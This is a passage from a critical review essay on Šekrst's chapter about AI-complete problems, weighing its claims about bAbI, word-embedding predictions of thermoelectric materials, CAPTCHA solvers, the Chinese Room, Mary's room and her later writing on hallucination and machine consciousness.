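For language, Šekrst turns to *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), by Weston, Bordes and colleagues, who were then at Facebook. They wrote a simulation in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and used it to generate short stories with questions. In a typical story, John is in the playground and picks up the football, and the question is where the football is. The 20 tasks, known as bAbI, test skills such as counting, negation and finding a path. The whole vocabulary is about 150 words.

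Weston and colleagues trained each system on 1,000 questions per task, tested it on another 1,000, and counted 95% accuracy as a pass. Their main system was a memory network, which stores the sentences of a story and searches for those relevant to the question. A standard recurrent network passed none of the 20 tasks, and the original memory network passed 7. An extended version, which could look up more than two sentences and take word order into account, passed 16.

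Šekrst writes that memory networks scored over 95% on most of the problems but failed on some because they could not use more than two supporting facts. This combines the results of two different networks. The extended version passed most of the tasks and scored 100% on questions that need three facts. Only the original version, which failed most of the tasks, was limited to two. The extended version could not count reliably, list several objects, reason about positions or find paths. It scored 36% on path-finding and still failed that task when given 10,000 training examples.

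This failure is more interesting than the one she mentions. A system has to search through possible steps to find a route from the den to the kitchen when it is told that the den is east of the hallway and the kitchen is north of the hallway. Weston and colleagues thought their networks would need a general search procedure for this. That was too pessimistic, at least for these puzzles. Mikael Henaff and colleagues reported in 2016 that a different kind of network could pass all 20 tasks with 10,000 examples each, so the chapter's account was already out of date when it was published.

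A system that passed every task would still not have solved the AI-complete problem of question answering, because Weston and colleagues designed the tasks as prerequisites. A system that fails them probably can't understand ordinary text, but one that passes may still be far from understanding it. The training data also helped the memory networks a good deal by marking which sentences in each story contained the relevant facts. Real text has no such marks unless somebody adds them.

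### Materials predicted from abstracts

The chapter's most striking success comes from materials science. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. The network learned to predict which words occur near each other, and in the process it gave each word a list of 200 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the formula of a battery material, for instance, has numbers similar to those of other battery materials.

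Tshitoyan and colleagues then looked for materials whose numbers were close to those of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn differences in temperature into electricity. Some of these materials had never appeared in an abstract with that word, and they treated those as predictions of new thermoelectric materials.

To test the method, they trained it only on abstracts from before a given year and checked which materials were studied afterwards. On average, its top 50 predictions were eight times as likely as random unstudied materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as random unstudied materials with a band gap, a property that most thermoelectrics have. CuGaTe₂ was one of the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009. Researchers reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it is now among the best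 known.

Šekrst says the model predicted discoveries before they happened. That seems right for CuGaTe₂, but it is too strong a claim for the top 50 as a whole, because the test counted whether researchers later *studied* a material as a thermoelectric, and they might study one that turns out to be poor. A program that was good at guessing which materials would become popular to study would also score well. There is some separate evidence of the candidates' quality. The ten best-ranked candidates with available calculations had an average computed power factor, one ingredient of thermoelectric performance, 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics.

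This is the chapter's best support for her closing suggestion that machines may do "even better" than people, since the program found connections that specialists had missed. But it only weakly supports removing people from the process, because scientists wrote all 3.3 million abstracts, even though nobody labelled them for the program. Tshitoyan and colleagues describe the result as knowledge already latent in past publications.

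### CAPTCHAs and the human factor

The title's claim depends mainly on CAPTCHAs. Šekrst cites *Yet Another Text Captcha Solver* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2018), which tested a program on 33 kinds of text CAPTCHA, including 11 used on 32 of the 50 most popular websites. The program was more accurate than four earlier solvers on every kind, and it could solve a CAPTCHA within 0.05 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics processor. Šekrst adds that the program reached 100% accuracy "on a number of sites". Later in the chapter, she says without this qualification that deep-learning models can reach 100%.

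Šekrst concludes that deep learning can solve an AI-hard problem without any human factor. The evidence is weak both that the problem was AI-hard and that people were unnecessary.

Roman Yampolskiy, whose definition of AI-hardness Šekrst adopts, rules out chess because a chess position cannot encode an arbitrary question. Distorted letters fail for a similar reason. A CAPTCHA could display "What is the capital of France?" in distorted letters, but the correct response would be to type those words, not "Paris", so the task only requires reading the question. Nobody has therefore shown that CAPTCHAs are AI-hard in this sense.

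If they were, a fast CAPTCHA solver would have given a fast method for every problem that any human mind can solve, and artificial general intelligence would have arrived in 2018. Šekrst says that it had not arrived when she wrote.

Luis von Ahn and his colleagues called CAPTCHAs hard AI problems, but only in their weaker sense, which depends on agreement among researchers. As Šekrst says, a program that beat a CAPTCHA would solve an open problem, and that problem was reading distorted text.

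Šekrst is right that the solver eliminated the "human factor" if that means nobody has to type the answer. But people designed the system, and it needed about 500 genuine CAPTCHAs, where earlier methods would have needed millions. Lancaster University's press release about the work, *New attack could make website security captchas obsolete*, describes "little human involvement", which is more accurate than claiming there was none.

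Šekrst also says that the CAPTCHA was solved "in optimal computational complexities". A time of 0.05 seconds shows that the program is fast on images of ordinary size, but not how the time would grow with longer strings of letters or that no faster method exists.

### Specialised and general systems since 2020

Šekrst concludes from Milan and Weston that "problem-specific models outperform general solutions", but leaves open whether a collection of specific solutions might eventually form part of a general one. Weston and colleagues' results only slightly support this conclusion. A single extended memory network trained on all 20 tasks together had an average accuracy of 92%, compared with 93% for networks trained separately on each task. It passed 13 tasks, while the separate networks passed 16, but it did a little better on four tasks, including counting and reasoning about positions.

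The lesson has since turned out to be wrong for language. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing tests in which a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, judges chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. GPT-4.5 is a general language model that also answers questions and writes programs, and nobody built it specially for the imitation game. This test was much easier than the one in Yampolskiy's proof, though, which requires a correct answer to anything that any human could answer.

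Šekrst lists Bongard problems as still AI-hard, although nobody has shown that they are AI-hard in Yampolskiy's sense. In these visual puzzles, named after the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, six pictures on the left share a property, such as being convex, that the six on the right lack, and the solver has to say what it is. Antonia Wüst and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best general model they tested, OpenAI's o1, solved fewer than half of 100 classic problems. Several generations of stronger models have followed, so that result may not reflect what models can do in late 2026. A high score on the classic problems would also be hard to interpret, because their solutions have been online for years and a model may have seen them in training.

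Specialised methods have held up best in routing. In 2025 William Cook and colleagues found a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea and proved that it was the shortest possible for the travel times they used. They used methods that mathematicians had developed over decades for this one problem, not a neural network. A program by Keld Helsgaun, whose solver Yi and colleagues had used to combine their crowd's routes, produced the tour. A general model can write code that calls such a solver, so it does not need to be good at finding routes itself.

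## Whether solving a problem amounts to understanding it, and how the chapter was received

The program that found the shortest walking tour of South Korea's bars presumably didn't understand what a bar is, and the task didn't require it to. People care more about whether a machine understands what it is doing when the task involves language. In her third section, Šekrst discusses philosophers who doubted that good performance could ever show understanding. She returns to them on the last page, where she suggests that enough training data might give a machine experience.

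### Leibniz's mill and the hard problem

The oldest argument is Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's, from 1714. In Šekrst's version, we imagine walking around inside a brain enlarged to the size of a mill. We would find nothing there that explained perception. She uses the term "Leibniz's gap" for our inability to observe mental states by examining the brain's processes.

A footnote then restates the point as "material things like brains, and hence computers, cannot have mental states", which is a much stronger claim and doesn't follow. Someone walking through an enlarged chess computer would see only switches, yet the computer would still be playing chess. The argument also applies equally to brains, so it can't count against computers in particular.

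A defender of Leibniz could reply that a patient visitor would eventually work out how the switches produce good moves, whereas no amount of study would explain perception in the same way. David Chalmers made a similar distinction in 1995. His "easy" problems of consciousness concern what a mind does. Šekrst lists seven, including telling stimuli apart, reporting one's mental states, focusing attention and controlling one's behaviour. They may take centuries to solve, but we know that solving one means finding a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is why any experience accompanies these functions. Yampolskiy's *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* (2017) connects it with philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave just as we do but lack experience.

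Šekrst's own examples are less helpful. She says that two people may have different sensations when they eat a chocolate bar, and one person may enjoy Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* while another hates it. Differences in upbringing or in the brain might explain the second case, both listeners can report their opinions, and the hard problem would remain even if everyone enjoyed the piece.

AI-complete problems belong with the easy problems of consciousness. Yampolskiy's Human Oracle receives a string of text and returns another, so his definition depends only on the oracle's output. A philosophical zombie could serve as the oracle even though it experiences nothing. A machine could therefore solve every AI-complete problem, exactly or approximately, and we still wouldn't know whether it experienced anything.

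### The Chinese Room

In 1980, John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. Chinese speakers pass in questions, and the person follows rules for matching shapes and passes out answers that convince them that the person understands Chinese. According to Searle, the person does everything a computer does when it runs a program, but still understands no Chinese.

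Šekrst's footnote on Searle's Chinese Room leaves out the person in the room. In it, a computer passes a Turing test in Chinese, and Searle asks whether it really understands or merely simulates understanding. Searle does ask this, but his answer depends on the person in the room, because we can imagine being that person and not understanding a word. Yampolskiy lists the Chinese Room with Amazon's Mechanical Turk among systems that use people for work computers can't do, and remarks that adding a human may reduce how much a system seems to understand.

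The best-known objection, which Searle discussed in his original paper and Šekrst doesn't mention, is that the person is only one part of the system, and no single neuron understands Chinese either. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, leaving no other part to do the understanding. His critics think the person's head would then contain a system that understands Chinese, even though the person can't tell.

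The dispute is about whether understanding a language is anything more than being able to do everything its speakers do with it. If that ability is all there is to understanding, a system that completely solves the language problem understands language; otherwise, testing a system's answers cannot settle whether it understands.

### "Strong AI" in two senses

Šekrst needs to separate Searle's question about understanding from questions about ability, but she uses "strong AI" in two senses, which makes this difficult. In her second section, she writes that solving an AI-complete problem "would be equal to" achieving strong AI. In her fourth, she writes that such solutions "would certainly fall under the umbrella of weak AI", while whether they amount to "real understanding, i.e. strong AI" remains open.

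These passages contradict each other if "strong AI" means the same thing in both, but they are compatible if the first is about AGI and the second uses the term in Searle's sense. Solving an AI-complete problem would then give us AGI and leave Searle's question unanswered. This position is sensible and probably the one she intends.

But the next paragraph goes back to ability. Šekrst writes that strong AI need only be human-like, and cites a 2018 proposal by Michaël Trazzi and Yampolskiy for "artificial stupidity", which would limit a machine to human powers. She suggests that the slow school method of multiplication might need to return. Multiplying slowly would help a machine pass for a person, but would not bring it closer to understanding numbers in Searle's sense.

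Programmers had already mixed up the two senses by 1991, when the Jargon File used "strong AI" for building a human-level intelligence. Searle had used it in 1980 for a claim about minds. "Weak AI" is ambiguous too. Groppe and Jain (2024), in *The Way Forward with AI-Complete Problems*, use it for narrow systems that can do only specific tasks, and define AI-complete problems as those beyond such systems. A solution to an AI-complete problem therefore cannot be weak AI in their sense, though it could be in Searle's, as Šekrst says.

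### Mary and the training data

In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room with a black-and-white monitor. She has learned every physical fact about colour and vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. If she already knew all the physical facts, this can't be one of them, and physicalism, the view that the physical facts are all the facts, would be false.

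Šekrst uses the story to argue that experience in machines "is still miles away from being tackled". She adds, citing Yampolskiy, that feeling pain and knowing about pain are different internal states. This distinction holds even if Jackson's argument fails, as Jackson himself later decided it did. Some physicalists say that Mary gains only an ability, such as recognising and imagining red. Even on their view, a network that had merely read everything about colour would at best be in Mary's position before she left the room.

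Daniel Dennett replied in 1991 that we fail to take the story seriously, because it requires Mary to know everything and we imagine her knowing only a great deal. If she knew everything, she would already know how her brain would react to a coloured flower, and could predict the feelings that came with it. In Dennett's version, her captors try to trick her with a blue banana and she spots the trick at once.

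Šekrst then turns to machines and suggests that perhaps, if we could train a network on enough data, "the notion of experience would be instantly reachable".

This doesn't follow from Dennett's reply, because Mary is conscious from the start and has had a lifetime of experiences in black, white and grey. Dennett claims only that such a person, with complete knowledge, could work out what a further experience would be like, not that knowledge could produce experience in something that had none. Even on his account, Mary isn't seeing red when she predicts it from inside the room.

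His reply also depends on the difference between knowing a great deal and knowing everything. Even a large training set doesn't contain everything, and more data of the same kind need not supply what is missing. Ten times as many abstracts might have improved the network that predicted thermoelectric materials, but there is no reason to think they would have enabled it to feel heat.

Training by gradient descent also needs a loss to lower, and nobody knows how to calculate one for experience. Engineers could reward a network for describing colours as people do, but it might learn to describe them perfectly without experiencing them. The "good enough" argument fails for experience, since we can't say what a nearly correct experience would be or check whether a machine has one.

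Dennett's wider philosophy would have given Šekrst a better argument. He thinks that once we have explained everything a mind does, there is nothing further about experience to explain. On this view, a machine with the right internal organisation would be conscious, and training might be one way to produce that organisation. The amount of data would matter only indirectly. But this view denies that there is a hard problem, while Šekrst calls the problem "even greater than AI-complete problems" and says that there has been no progress on it at all.

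Šekrst may mean only the concept when she writes "the notion of experience". A language model can learn to use the word "experience" correctly, but that would not address the hard problem either.

### Consciousness-complete problems

Yampolskiy (2013), in *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness*, added a class of "C-complete", or consciousness-complete, problems. Šekrst describes these as problems of artificially reproducing the internal states of a human mind. The oracle for them takes the same input as the Human Oracle but gives no output and only changes its own internal state. Presumably the input could be a picture of a red flower and the result would be the experience of seeing it. Satisfiability was the first problem shown to be NP-complete, and Yampolskiy suspects that consciousness will be the first shown to be C-complete.

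The proposal usefully separates experience from ability, which Šekrst's use of "strong AI" doesn't do. However, a class of complete problems needs reductions, and reductions normally need outputs. For example, a traveller who turns a road map into a travelling-salesman problem has to get an answer back. An oracle with no output couldn't return one, and nobody outside could check whether it had solved anything.

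One could instead define reduction so that one experience reduces to another if anything capable of the second is also capable of the first. Probably no particular experience would be complete in this sense. Some people born unable to feel pain see colours normally, so the capacity to see colours does not imply the capacity to feel pain. "Consciousness" in general might be complete if it meant the capacity for every human experience, but then it would be complete by definition, much as the Turing test was.

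Yampolskiy had already used "complete" loosely in his 2012 paper, where he suggested calling problems "Computer-Complete" or "Animal-Complete" if computers or animals can solve them. Neither class involves reductions. "C-complete" likewise refers to a kind of problem without specifying how those problems are related.

### Šekrst's later work

Šekrst later separated the two senses of strong AI in *Chinese Chat Room* (2024). There she uses the term mainly in Searle's sense, though she says that AGI is often considered one definition of it. She adds that nobody knows whether AGI-level performance requires consciousness.

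The paper is about hallucinations, the false or unverifiable statements that language models present as fact. Šekrst worries that people who say ChatGPT "believes" something are unknowingly assuming it has a mind. She recommends talking about AI-complete problems instead, and cites her 2020 chapter in a footnote. She writes that AI-completeness seems "more precise and more philosophically inclined" than questions about consciousness and imitation games.

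This is good advice in one respect, since we can ask whether a machine translates as well as a person without deciding whether it is conscious. But she uses Yampolskiy's definition, and his first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, which is the imitation game. It is also unclear where the extra precision comes from. In 2020 she wrote that AI-complete problems "are not mathematically defined yet", and the 2024 paper offers no new definition. Her list of AI-complete problems also includes language understanding and knowledge representation, which use the mental vocabulary she wanted to avoid.

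Šekrst makes a better version of the "good enough" argument in the same paper. She borrows reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. She argues that people don't have to be infallible to know things, so it would be unfair to demand infallibility of machines. She cites a hallucination rate of 2.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 10–20% for some other models, and concludes that models can count as generally reliable if engineers add safeguards such as looking facts up in an outside source.

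A statement, unlike an experience, can be checked, because it is true or false. But the 2.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a test of whether summaries agree with the documents supplied, which is a different task from answering questions about the world. Šekrst herself calls it "just a sample metric". Reliabilism is also a theory about beliefs, and elsewhere in the paper she says we are not ready to attribute beliefs to machines.

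Šekrst has since written more directly about consciousness. In *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2025), she considers whether people could mistake hallucinations for signs of emerging intelligence. In her January 2026 post about *The Illusion Engine* (Springer, 2025), she goes further and asks whether a machine that hallucinates might "come closer to something like experience". She doesn't mention AI-completeness in the post.

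This is quite a change from *Chinese Chat Room*, where she warned that the word "hallucination" wrongly suggests perception, and counted a Microsoft chatbot's declaration of love to a journalist as a hallucination. In the post she still calls the word a misnomer, but suggests that hallucinations might be "the first glimpse of synthetic imagination". She writes that we are confident today that a model claiming to be sentient is hallucinating, and wonders whether we will be so sure "when version 125 insists on its own awareness".

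Šekrst follows the neuroscientist Anil Seth in describing human consciousness as a continuing negotiation between prediction and reality, and asks what we should conclude if a machine shows the same pattern. We should probably conclude little, since the pattern is very common. A car's navigation software predicts where the car will be, compares this with satellite signals and corrects itself, yet nobody thinks it has experiences. Seth himself doubts that AI systems are conscious, partly because he thinks experience depends on being alive. Version 125's insistence would also be poor evidence of consciousness, because language models learn from text by people, who often talk about their own awareness.

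Šekrst says the book does not claim to settle the question. The question is still better than the chapter's, because it concerns how a system works rather than how much data it has seen.

### Citations, Wikipedia and other uses of the term

The chapter has attracted little attention from other scholars. In early 2025, PhilArchive, the open archive that hosts it, listed one work citing it, Šekrst's own *Chinese Chat Room*. The archive focuses on philosophy and could easily miss a computer-science paper that cites the chapter, but web searches also show no independent scholarly citations and no reviews of the book.

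The main exception is Wikipedia, whose article on AI-completeness cites the chapter three times. Two of the citations support entries in a list of suspected AI-complete problems: Bongard problems and dealing with unexpected circumstances. Šekrst mentions both, but she calls Bongard problems AI-hard, not AI-complete.

The third citation is for a one-sentence summary of her view, and an edit has changed its meaning. In 2024 the sentence said that a polynomial solution to AI-complete problems would not necessarily solve the issue of "strong AI", which was a fair report of her fourth section if readers took "strong AI" in Searle's sense. The article now says "artificial general intelligence" instead, which contradicts her second section and the usual meaning of "AI-complete". The editor may have thought "strong AI" and "artificial general intelligence" were synonyms, as Šekrst's own usage sometimes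 suggests.

According to the rest of the sentence, she emphasises a lack of complexity research as the limiting factor on the way to AGI. Her ambiguous last sentence can be read this way, but a reader of the article would not know that there is another reading.

In 2012, Yampolskiy cited Wikipedia's article on AI-completeness for the origin of the term and for the suggestion that machine translation is AI-complete. The article now cites him for the formal definition.

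Groppe and Jain use the term "AI-complete" without any complexity theory in their editorial for a special issue of the journal *New Generation Computing*. None of the editorial's 17 references is to Šekrst, Yampolskiy or Shapiro. Their example of an AI-complete problem is translation, which they say involves reasoning, context and social intelligence as well as two languages. This is a reason to think translation is hard, but they don't show that a perfect translator could do everything else a person can. The papers they introduce are about much narrower tasks, such as detecting depression from social-media posts and classifying thunderstorms in the Indian city of Ranchi.

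They also disagree with Šekrst about deep learning, though they were not replying to her. They think accuracy alone is not enough, because people need to know why a system gave its answer to trust it. They want to combine neural networks with explicit stores of facts and relations, which they expect would make the answers easier to explain. If they are right, a machine could answer as well as a person and still not be good enough to use.
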